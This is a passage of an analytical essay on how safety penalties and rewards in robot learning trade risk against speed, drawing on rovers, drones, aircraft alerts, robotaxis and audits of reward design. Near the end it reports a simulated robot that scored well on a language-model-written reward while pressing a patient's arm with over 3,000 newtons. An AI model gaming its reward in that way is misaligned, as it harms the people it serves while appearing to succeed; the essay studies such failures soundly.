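| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
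| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

After the researchers switched off the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than the agent trained with no protection. Presumably the filter had corrected the agent's mistakes without penalizing it, so it never learned to avoid them. Neufeld and Dargasz found the reverse problem in agents that had trained without a filter and then had to act with one. *SEA-Nav* (2026), which trains four-legged robots, warns of the same mismatch and includes its barrier in training.

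Most of what the agent retained came from the reward term. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. The filter made more difference when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The agent trained with both the filter and the reward term then reached 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with the reward term alone. Agents with the filter also learned faster and stayed safe throughout training.

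A safety filter does not always speed up learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an existing safety layer slowed its agents, particularly at the start. Its proposed remedy reduces only movements towards the danger. Replacing the filter with a heavy penalty also has a drawback, since *SEA-Nav* notes that excessive collision penalties make robots move too timidly.

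Yang and colleagues also trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with both the filter and the reward term, then ran it without the filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a robot trained without the safety terms caught its feet on them and stumbled. The paper gives no success rates for these trials.

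The real robot runs without the filter because its computing power is limited and its sensors are noisy. But in the simulated test, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. That is a large increase for a robot operating near people, so a designer who can run the filter on the robot should keep it.

### When accidents in training matter

Yang and colleagues used the filter only in simulation, so it prevented no real accidents during training. A simulated robot that falls down the stairs hurts nobody and wastes a little computing time. If the 51 lost robots are simulated, the designer has no moral reason to prefer SARSA to Q-learning and can let the agent fall as often as learning requires.

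Training in the field is different because a real violation can damage the robot or its surroundings, or harm people, as *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out. In a fenced test yard, damage mainly costs money. If a delivery robot learns on a public pavement, the people it hits in its first weeks are harmed in making it safer for those who meet it later, and a good final policy does nothing for the people already hit. The usual defence, that the agent had to learn somehow, is also weak if the designer already knew enough to start it on the long route.

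Simulation removes this problem only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Suppose it gives the short route a 2% risk when the true figure is 5%. With L at 200, the trained robot takes the short route, because it would switch only if its risk estimate were above 3.5%. If it goes on learning in the field and gives its simulated estimate the weight of 1,000 trips, it needs about 1,000 real trips and 50 losses before it switches. An agent with no simulated training would have suffered about as many losses, and the extra confidence from the simulator delayed the correction.

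### A rover on soil that the simulator left out

Levy and colleagues study this problem with ERNEST, a 75-kilogram test rover that can shift its weight and crawl by moving its front suspension. Ordinary simulators model slipping and sinking, but not how soil flows and forms ruts under a struggling wheel. Simulators that model this are too slow for reinforcement learning, so the rover has to finish learning on the real slope.

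The TERRA method starts with a model, trained in simulation, that predicts the results of the rover's actions. A second network predicts where the model's errors will matter most for the task reward, and the planner adds a bonus for going there. The bonus is large for errors about forward progress and small for errors about distant terrain. It also shrinks as the rover corrects its model, unlike the novelty bonus that kept sending the two-route robot back to danger.

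In simulation, the rover had to climb a 20-degree slope of loose soil after training either without slopes or only on ground with good grip. It succeeded in about 90% of cases by the fifth attempt. The evidence that the bonus helps is modest. Without it, the success rate at the fifth attempt was still 85% after either kind of training, although the rover used more energy before its first success. After training only on ground with good grip, a version with neither the bonus nor the special weighting of errors reached 87%.

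After the firm-ground training, the rover reached the top of a real 15-degree slope of damp artificial Martian soil on its third attempt. After the training without slopes, it needed five attempts. In the failed attempts, it dug itself into a rut or left the permitted area. The reward increases with forward progress and decreases when the rover drifts off course or moves its suspension. It has no term for getting stuck, which lowers the reward only by stopping the rover.

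Three attempts is very few for a learning robot, but on Mars the first could end the mission. Levy and colleagues could start another trial after the rover got stuck, which nobody can do on Mars. A mission could reduce the danger by letting the rover adapt on gentle slopes first and gradually accept steeper ones, much as Murali and colleagues expand their map. The rover would then need a measurement that warns it is getting stuck while it can still reverse, and neither study provides one.

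## What caution costs, and when the longer route does more harm

A rover that waits for better measurements loses time, and whenever somebody is depending on its arrival, that delay is an ethical problem as well as a practical one. Designers usually treat lost time as a loss of efficiency, which makes safety look like the ethical aim and speed like the practical one.

### Two minutes of delay in a cardiac arrest

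The reward that Rigley and colleagues took from a medical model for their defibrillator drone uses this formula for the patient's chance of survival:

S(t) = 0.549 t^(−0.584)

where t is the time to defibrillation in minutes. If the drone arrives after 5 minutes, the chance is 21.4%. After 7 minutes it is 17.6%. At the speed the researchers assumed, 12.5 metres per second, those two minutes correspond to a detour of 1.5 kilometres. Over 1,000 such flights, the detour costs about 38 lives.

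The detour is worth taking only if it prevents a comparable harm somewhere else. If it avoids a crowded square, and a bystander's life counts as much as the patient's, it has to lower the chance of killing a bystander by 3.8 percentage points, or one death in every 26 flights. Nobody would allow a drone that dangerous to fly. If the short route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a bystander and the long route has none, about 380 more patients die for every bystander the detour saves.

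The danger may also be to the drone itself. Suppose the risk of losing the drone is 5% on the direct route and 0.5% on the detour, as for the two-route robot, and that the patient dies if the drone doesn't arrive. The patient's chance of survival is then 20.4% by the direct route and 17.5% by the detour. The direct route remains better for the patient until its risk of losing the drone exceeds about 18%. A designer who makes the drone take the detour at a lower risk than that is putting hardware ahead of the patient, even if the reward term is named "safety". Svegliato and colleagues count extra travel time as the "price of morality", but here the extra time would lower the patient's chance of survival.

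The harm from a delay also depends on how long the drone would otherwise take to arrive. A two-minute detour lowers the chance of survival by 12 percentage points if the drone would have arrived in 2 minutes, but by only 0.8 points if it would have taken 15. A reward with a fixed penalty per step penalizes both detours equally. This does no harm when speed is the only aim, but when the reward also includes risk to bystanders, a fixed penalty will make the drone too cautious near the patient or too reckless far away.

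These figures are less exact than they look. Rigley and colleagues add a minute for packing the drone and setting up the defibrillator. If 5 and 7 minutes are only the flight times, the detour lowers survival by 3.0 percentage points, from 19.3% to 16.3%. The added minute also prevents the formula from giving a chance of survival above 100%, which it does for any time under about 21 seconds. A curve fitted to past cases may not show exactly how a shorter delay would affect one patient, because patients who get quick treatment may differ in other ways.

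### The freezing robot

Too much caution can stop a robot from moving at all. If the two-route robot stays where it is, it forgoes the 50 for arriving but risks nothing. Taking the long route lowers its expected reward by 12 + 0.005L, which is more than 50 once the penalty L exceeds 7,600. A designer who raises L to 10,000 for extra safety therefore gets a robot that never sets out. With a penalty between 133 and 7,600, it would have taken the long route.

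In a crowd, the same thing can happen mid-run. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. A robot predicts where each person will walk, and its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. A few seconds ahead, the places where people might be cover the whole corridor. Every path then looks too risky, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves. For example, if the risk limit is 5% per path and five people each add an independent 2% risk, any path past them has a risk of about 9.6%, so the robot has no permitted way forward.

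Better predictions of each person's movements are only part of the remedy, because a dense enough crowd has no gap even if the robot predicts perfectly where everyone would walk without it. People get through such crowds by making room for one another, so Trautman and Krause predicted the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together, and their robot could plan for a gap to open as it approached. But a robot that relies on people stepping aside may collide with someone who hasn't seen it.

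Standing still isn't always safe. A robot that freezes in a doorway blocks the people behind it, and one that freezes on a road may be hit.

The crowd controller in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments*, which does not use reinforcement learning, froze in nearly every run at its strictest setting. Even at its loosest setting, about 32% of runs ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. With the adaptive risk level and the wider safety zone, that share fell to 2.5%, and each percentage-point reduction in collisions added about 28 centimetres to the average successful path. There is no comparable figure for the strictest setting, where the robot almost never arrived.

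### Rewards that reduce collisions and distance together

Safety requires a longer path only if no other design would give a path that is both safer and shorter. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and revise reward functions for a simulated robot in a crowd, then trained the robot on them by reinforcement learning. Training a full policy for every candidate would have taken too long, so the system first checked whether each reward ranked recorded runs sensibly, then trained small policies, and trained full policies only for the most promising rewards.

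They compared the result with CrowdNav++, a learned policy with a hand-designed reward, and with Eureka and CARD, two other ways of getting a language model to write rewards. The social force model and ORCA are older methods that steer by fixed rules. With people whose behaviour varied at random, the results were:

| Method | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Path length | Intrusion time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
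| Social force | 29.3% | 21.4% | 49.6% | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| ORCA | 69.1% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% | 21.3 | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 20.9 | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 20.4 | 7.7 |

EvoNav's robot collided less often than the one with the hand-designed reward, and its paths were about 4% shorter. Some of the extra distance under the hand-designed reward therefore did nothing to prevent collisions. Comparing CrowdNav++ with ORCA would have overestimated how much distance caution adds.

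The result is less favorable on the intrusion time ratio, in the last column, which measures how much of the time the robot is in space that people are about to enter. The ratio rose from 4.2 to 7.7, and from 3.1 to 8.9 when people behaved more uniformly. In the more uniform case, paths also became about 11% shorter. The robot seems to have saved distance by cutting closer in front of people without touching them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much their comfort matters.

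Path length by itself is a poor guide, since the social force model had the shortest average path but failed in about 70% of runs. Zhao and colleagues also compare whole reward functions that differ in many terms, so a designer can't use their figures to work out what would be lost by raising the collision penalty slightly. To find out, the designer would have to change that weight alone and retrain the robot for each value.

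### Hazard checks and slip limits on Mars

On 11 October 2026, NASA's Perseverance rover set the record for the longest distance driven by any vehicle on another world (NASA, 2026). Gough (2026), in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, gives the total as 45.22 kilometres and credits the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav. AutoNav does not use reinforcement learning. Balaban, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *SHERPA*, describe it as a variant of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the path with the lowest total penalty through a map.

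The rover considers about 1,700 paths at a time, mostly within 6 metres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). It ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, then runs a slow collision check on the best few. *MLNav* (2022) explains that the search may end once it has found a safe path and run a set number of checks. The rover may therefore take a worse path than necessary, but it doesn't take a path that fails the collision check to shorten the drive.

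The main drawback of this caution is the computing time it takes, which engineers can reduce without accepting more risk. The older Curiosity rover had to stop to calculate a path, while Perseverance usually calculates as it drives and stops only when it can't find a safe path quickly. In 2023, Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

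*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the engineers' account of driving the Perseverance rover up and over the rim of Jezero Crater. It reports that over 90% of all driving was autonomous, but according to its table, the rover covered only 75% of the distance in the mode that steers round hazards. The rover was faster on average in that mode, at 93 metres an hour, than when it followed commands from Earth without reacting to hazards, at 82. This isn't a fair test of whether avoiding hazards slows the rover, because the planners choose the mode to suit the ground.

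The drawbacks of caution were clearest when safety checks stopped the rover. The rover measures its movement by tracking features in camera images, a method called visual odometry, and it ends a drive if the method keeps failing. In late 2024 this happened on two days on a 75-metre stretch with no features to track, although the ground was firm. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres, and the rover got across. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

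On a sandy slope called Summerland Trail, many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much, even after the planners allowed the rover to keep driving itself at more than 50% slip. They also tried driving backwards and across the slope. The rover eventually climbed the hill along the northern side, where rocks showed through the sand. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so the rover moved less than 6 centimetres for each metre its wheels turned. The science team gave up on studying the bedrock there.

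These cases are good evidence that a safety limit can use up days of driving or make a rover miss a scientific target. In the first case, the limit was stricter than that ground required, and the planners had engineering evidence for relaxing it. At Midtoya the rover missed its target, but a rover with a looser limit might have got stuck in front of the same rocks.

NASA has also tried planning the overall route with Anthropic's Claude models, which picked waypoints from orbital images and slope data. Perseverance drove 210 metres along these waypoints on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. Human planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. NASA says engineers first tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover. The models planned the drives without learning from rewards on Mars. The drives show that such a planner can produce a usable route, but no human-planned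 drive covered the same ground, so it is unclear whether the models were more or less cautious than the usual planners.

### Science against risk

Rover operators value discoveries more than distance covered. *An Approach to Science and Risk-Aware Planetary Rover Exploration* (Candela and Wettergreen, 2022) presents a planner that limits risk while searching for the most scientifically useful path. The planner uses models to estimate risk and scientific value, and it is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

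The science value depends on how sure the rover is about the minerals around it. Staying to take more measurements is worth more when it is unsure, and going somewhere new is worth more when it can already identify the rocks with confidence. The risk is the wheel slip that a second model predicts from the ground's shape and material. Candela and Wettergreen ran a simulated rover on real Martian terrain data with different levels of risk and compared how much science each trip produced.

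*Balancing risk and reward in planetary exploration*, in Innovations Report, quotes Candela as saying that even the high-risk simulations had "plenty of areas for the rover to explore". If that holds for a real site, a tight limit on risk sacrifices little science there, because the rover can study something else. It sacrifices far more when the rover needs to reach one particular outcrop, as at Midtoya.

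A rover can get stuck on the direct route and never arrive. *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) reports a field test in which researchers steered a rover by remote control along two paths, one straight from goal to goal and one that avoided ground marked as risky on a map of soil strength. The rover slowed down and finally stopped on the straight path, but it kept a fairly steady speed on the other and got through. The steering involved no learning, and a single comparison can't show how often this happens. But the test does show why comparing routes by length alone is misleading when a rover might get stuck.

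A slower route can also be more dangerous. NASA designed the VIPER rover to look for ice near the Moon's south pole, where long shadows move quickly over the ground. The rover runs on solar power and can work for about ten hours in shadow. For roughly two weeks each month it has no contact with Earth, so it has to park somewhere that never stays dark for more than 50 hours. A detour round a steep slope could therefore make the rover late and leave it in the dark.

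Balaban and colleagues' planner simulates the whole mission as a Markov decision process. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to try many sequences of moves and keeps the plan with the best expected science score, taking into account the rover's health and how well the plan would withstand delays. It also caps slopes at 15 degrees. This is close to reinforcement learning because it improves a plan through simulated trial and error on a reward, but it plans for one mission from a known model and does not train a general policy.

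The team then tests each plan with random changes in speed, power use and communications. They used the same simulations to check whether the rover could do without one of its three solar panels, and decided to keep all three. They also estimated the effect of driving towards the Sun, which dazzles the cameras and forces the rover to zigzag. Such studies can estimate the drawbacks of a precaution before anyone builds it, but only if the models of speed and power are right.

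### Aircraft warnings and the cost of a needless alert

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A needless alert does harm because it makes the crew manoeuvre suddenly, disrupts the controller's plan, and may send the aircraft towards a third one. Pilots who get many needless alerts may also stop trusting them.

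Mykel Kochenderfer and other engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who developed the logic for the US Federal Aviation Administration, therefore assigned penalties to both kinds of failure. A near-collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has by far the largest penalty. Issuing an alert has a small one, and so does changing an alert after the pilot has started to respond. A computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet to calculate which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stores the results in a table that the system uses in flight.

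An example with invented numbers shows how the costs determine the timing. Two aircraft are converging, and there is a 3% chance of a near-collision if nobody acts. An alert now would cut that to 0.1%. If the system waits ten seconds, four out of five such encounters resolve themselves, and an alert in the remaining fifth leaves a 1% chance of a near-collision. Let a near-collision cost 1 and an alert cost a. The expected costs are

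- alert now: a + 0.001
- wait, then alert if necessary: 0.2 × (a + 0.01)

If the penalty for an alert, a, is 0.01 of the penalty for a near-collision, the expected penalty is 0.011 for alerting at once and 0.004 for waiting, so the system waits. Waiting leads to 80% fewer alerts but doubles the risk of a near-collision from 0.1% to 0.2%. If a is below 0.00125, the system alerts at once.

The engineers ran the logic on large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings and measured the rates of near-collisions and alerts. They then adjusted the penalties, recalculated the table and repeated the process, aiming for an acceptable combination of the two rates. This meant they did not have to decide how much an alert matters compared with a near-collision. Penalties set this way are easier to defend than a single one that a programmer has guessed, although somebody still has to say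 which combination is acceptable.

The computer calculates the best advice from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave and doesn't learn by trial and error, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But the mathematical problem is the same, and a learning agent with those penalties would face the same choice about when to alert. The results also depend on the model, so if real pilots respond more slowly than simulated ones, waiting is more dangerous than the table implies.

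### Robotaxis that stop too often and drive too boldly

Driverless taxis must balance the same two failures in traffic. Hively (2026) notes in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that some passengers have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla expand their services.

The best-known case of too much caution came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, holding up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage had caused a surge of requests. It promised an update that would let the cars cross such junctions more decisively. Asking for confirmation does little harm when one car does it at one junction, but when hundreds do it at once, they can block the roads that ambulances need.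 If a blocked road delays a defibrillator's arrival from 5 minutes to 7, it harms the patient as much as the drone's detour does.

Waymo had already made its cars more assertive during 2025, arguing that hesitant cars disrupt surrounding traffic. That October, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into the opposite failure, too little caution, after a Waymo car drove around a school bus stopped with its lights flashing. In December, Waymo recalled its software to correct how the cars behave around school buses.

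The school-bus failures may have come from a separate fault in recognising when a bus has stopped for children, so the order of events doesn't prove that more assertive driving caused them. But the two cases do show that a single setting for caution would be a poor design, because making cars more assertive everywhere would fix the long waits at dead traffic lights and make the school-bus failures worse. A car that waits too long at a dead light harms others, whereas waiting at a school bus delays the car by a minute and protects children.

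Waymo's researchers have published methods that combine imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning. The company doesn't publish the rewards or weights used in its cars, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the cars more assertive by changing a penalty, a rule or the training data.

### Why accident-free driving doesn't settle the price

Only a simulator lets a designer run the same machine over the same ground with ten different penalties and count the collisions and metres travelled at each. This is the most direct way to measure the downsides of caution, but it covers only the harms and delays that somebody has put into the simulator. A rover simulator with good visibility everywhere would not have shown the days that Perseverance lost on featureless ground.

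Field records include such surprises, but they can't show the accidents that a precaution prevented. Perseverance has survived 45 kilometres of driving. Even if every kilometre were equally dangerous, that record could not rule out an average of one loss every 15 kilometres with 95% confidence. It is far too short to show whether a slightly looser slip limit would be safe. The planners who relaxed the check on visual odometry relied instead on what engineers knew about the rover's ability to free itself.

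Robotaxis drive enough miles for their operators to count real crashes. But their software changes often, and an update may alter perception as well as assertiveness, so comparing crash rates before and after it can't isolate the effect of bolder driving. A company could measure that effect by running two assertiveness settings in otherwise identical cars on the same streets. The people on those streets would bear the risk of the experiment, probably without knowing about it.

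## Whose risk counts, and who may set the numbers

A company that tries out a riskier setting on public streets decides how much risk other people run. The penalty L doesn't show this, because it is the same whoever suffers the loss. A machine can often move risk from one person to another, so its designer also has to decide how to divide it among them. It is far from obvious who has the right to make that decision.

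### Three ways to share out a risk

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger can pass a pedestrian in two ways. Path A puts a 4% risk of injury on the pedestrian and none on the passenger. Path B puts 2.5% on each. The injury would be equally severe for both people. (Real risks are far smaller, but these make the sums easy.)

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 4% | 2.5% |
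| Risk to the passenger | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average risk | 2% | 2.5% |
| Difference between the two | 4 points | 0 points |
| Highest risk to anyone | 4% | 2.5% |

Let R_i be the risk to person i (probability times severity, as before) and n the number of people. Three principles for choosing a path are

- average: minimise (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n
- equality: minimise the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of people
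- worst-off: minimise the largest R_i

Path A is better under the average principle, while path B is better under equality and the worst-off principle. Over 1,000 such encounters, path A leads to about 40 injuries and path B to about 50. A supporter of the average principle can point out that path B causes ten more injuries. The pedestrians can answer that they suffer all 40 injuries on path A, compared with 25 on path B.

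Equality alone is a poor guide. A third path with a 10% risk for each person has no inequality, so the equality principle ranks it above path A, although path A is safer for both people.

### A planner that combines the principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines versions of all three principles, which Li and Okhrin also use in the cost for their driving agent. At every time step, the planner, which does not learn from a reward, generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one puts on every road user. It may exceed a maximum acceptable risk only if it has no acceptable alternative, so it stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the acceptable paths, it picks the one with the lowest total penalty for risk, travel time and discomfort.

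The planner's worst-off term depends only on the severity of the worst possible injury, not its probability. Paths A and B therefore tie on this term, and the choice depends on the average and equality terms. If the severity is 1 and the weights are equal, these two terms add up to 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 for path A and 0.025 for path B, so the car takes path B. It would take path A only if the designer weighted the average more than eight times as heavily as equality.

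When probability is ignored, a one-in-a-million chance of the worst possible injury counts as much as a certainty of it. Geisslinger and colleagues try to compensate by raising the severity to a power, which shrinks the term for lesser injuries. But the worst injury has a severity of 1, so raising it to a power doesn't change it.

Less visibly, the average and equality terms also give less weight to one person's danger when more people are safe nearby. If 18 more people are on the street, none of them in danger, Path A still puts a 4% risk on the same pedestrian, but the average falls from 2% to 0.2% and the inequality from 4 points to 0.4. The danger to that pedestrian then counts a tenth as much against travel time. The maximum acceptable risk limits this effect, since the planner applies it without dividing by the number of people.

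The planner also gives less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues say that this discount never gives the planner a reason to increase a responsible person's risk. Their printed formula does not guarantee that, because it divides the risks, but not the discount, by the number of road users. With four road users and a discount of one half, each extra point of risk to the responsible person adds 0.25 points to the average and subtracts 0.5, so the planner would gain by endangering that person. Dividing the discount by the number of road users too would fix this.

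They tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights, leaving out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They also ran a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one did, and only a little more on its own car. In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, although there were few accidents to compare.

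### People who never agreed to the risk

All three principles depend only on the size of each person's risk. A path C that put a 4.5% risk on the passenger and none on the pedestrian would have an average risk of 2.25%, and its inequality and highest risk would both be 4.5%, so it would rank below path A under every principle. That ranking doesn't take into account that the passenger, unlike the pedestrian, chose to get into the car and gains from the trip.

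The method in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) makes this difference clear. It classifies people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. On path A, the company decides and benefits without running any physical risk, while the pedestrian is exposed but neither benefits nor decides.

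Hansson also argues that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers and pedestrians can justify ordinary traffic to each other in this way, because most people are both at different times. A delivery drone may fail this test if it regularly flies over a village where nobody can order a delivery.

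Requiring consent is impractical because a robot on a pavement cannot ask everyone it passes, and a single refusal could stop it. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* discusses the wider form of this objection, that a right against all imposed risk would drastically restrict what anyone may do. People impose small risks on one another whenever they cycle or drive. Hansson's condition avoids this restriction, but someone has to judge whether the system is fair, and the people who run it have a stake in that judgment.

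In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) examines the idea of risk itself, separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. Suppose two robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. One keeps its distance and would hit a person only if a wheel came off. The other cuts between people and relies on nobody changing pace, even though people often do. The second robot's behaviour seems worse, but a reward that multiplies probability by severity penalises both equally.

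A designer can allow for consent by giving more weight to the risks of people who have not agreed to them, but somebody has to choose that weight too. Path C ranks above path A under the average principle if the pedestrian's risk has a weight of more than 1.125.

### What published rewards imply

The numbers in a published reward imply a trade-off between harms and goals, whether or not anyone intended it. In Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, a simulated spacecraft flies around another to inspect 99 points on its surface. It receives 0.1 for each new point and loses 1 for a collision, so a collision cancels the reward for ten new points.

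A collision also ends the run, so the spacecraft loses whatever reward it could still have earned. If it could still safely inspect 50 points, a collision lowers its total reward by 6. If only one point is left, it loses little beyond the collision penalty. Fuel and discounting aside, a spacecraft that can reach the last point only by a risky manoeuvre gains on average by trying it whenever the chance of a collision is below about 9%, though no operator of a real satellite would accept a risk that high.

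The reward also penalises fuel use, at a rate that can rise a hundredfold during training. At the final rate, the penalty for 10 metres per second of velocity change equals the penalty for a collision. Agents without extra sensors used 13.6 metres per second on average, so their fuel penalty was larger than the penalty for a crash. Hamilton and colleagues, who were studying sensors, took the reward from earlier researchers, who had kept it because it produced the behaviour they wanted. Researchers can reuse a number from paper to paper in this way without anyone defending it as a judgement about harm.

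He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, trained a navigation model for pavement robots with a reward of 2,000 for reaching the goal and −200 for a collision. Both events end the run, so colliding instead of arriving lowers the reward by 2,200, of which 2,000 is the lost goal reward. If we ignore the smaller reward terms, a robot that can either stand still or try for the goal gets a higher expected reward by trying, unless the chance of a collision is above about 91%.

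The same reward subtracts only 10 if the robot leaves the area where it may walk, which also ends the run. A robot about to hit a pedestrian therefore scores better by leaving the pavement. That is probably the right choice in a simulator, where the run then stops, but on a street the robot might roll into traffic. The test scores also reflect value judgements. A simulated run counts as a success if the robot gets within a metre of its goal with fewer than three collisions, so a robot can bump into two pedestrians and still succeed.

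### An audit of driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Thirteen clearly included shaping terms, which reward a way of driving instead of a result. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight identified which terms were shaping and which defined the task.

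For nine of the ten papers, it was possible to compare the return of a car that drives halfway and crashes with that of a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

They then calculated how safe a car would have to be before driving earned more than staying parked. This is the indifference point, the value of p at which

p × (return of a successful trip) + (1 − p) × (return of a crash) = return of staying parked

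where p is the probability of success. If crashes happen halfway, the distance per crash at that point is p/(1 − p) + 0.5 trips. Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash rates for American drivers, including an estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than those drunk teenagers. Under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they do and still earn more than by staying parked.

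The comparison is a little unfair, but not by enough to explain a 2,000-fold gap. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count every bump. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, and nobody had proposed putting these trained cars on the road.

The two-route robot also does badly on this test, because a penalty large enough to make it choose the right route can still be much too small to make it stay at home when it should. With L at 200, it rightly takes the long route over the short one. But if it can also stay at home and forgo the 50 for arriving, it sets out on a 12-step route whenever the chance of losing it is below 19%. To make it stay at home at any risk above 1%, the designer would have to raise L to 3,800.

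An agent that drives badly and is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move, so a designer might defend a low crash penalty as a training aid. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting with a better policy, or with a low penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves, so that the final policy is trained with the correct penalty.

The ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely in their audit date from 2017 to 2020. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) still found many rewards that gave every collision the same hand-set penalty, whether the car scraped a bumper or hit a pedestrian at speed. Other rewards varied the penalty by who was hit or how fast the car was going. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus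 for every step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

The indifference test is easy to apply to newer work, such as the driving benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). The reward for reaching the goal is 1. The collision penalty is a number drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. For crashes at 10 metres per second, ignoring the smaller reward terms, the highest penalty makes driving more rewarding than staying parked even if the car crashes once every 4.5 trips. With the lowest penalty, this is true even at one crash every 1.5 trips. Penalties on this scale may well train a good driver in simulation, but they don't state how much risk is acceptable.

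### Numbers found by trial and error

Designers usually choose such numbers by trial and error rather than by asking what a crash is worth. Of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight described how the reward was designed, and in all eight the designers had adjusted it until the agent behaved well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 specialists in reinforcement learning, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

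They also gave 30 people with training in the field an hour to write a reward for a small task. An agent on a grid had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. The participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the reward failed to do the task properly on at least one layout.

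The usual mistake was to rate how good each state is and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever, which gives it 0.3 at every step, even though the ranking sounds sensible. A designer who rates "near a pedestrian" and "late" this way could make a similar mistake.

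Most participants were students, and they had only an hour. But the task was far simpler than driving, and they had an incentive to do well because there was a bonus for the ten best agents.

Trial and error also fits the reward's numbers to one learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission when both were used with some standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well the trained agent did the task. Changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. A safety board that approves a set of penalties has therefore approved them for one algorithm and one discount factor, and an engineer who changes either should seek approval again.

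These findings also limit what readers can infer from a published reward. The reward shows what a perfect learner would do, but the designer's beliefs may be very different. For example, the −200 in the navigation model probably doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of how bad it is for a pedestrian to be injured.

Language models have since taken over much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six systems in which a model writes rewards, trains agents on them and revises the rewards after seeing the results. Higher scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. In one simulated task, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

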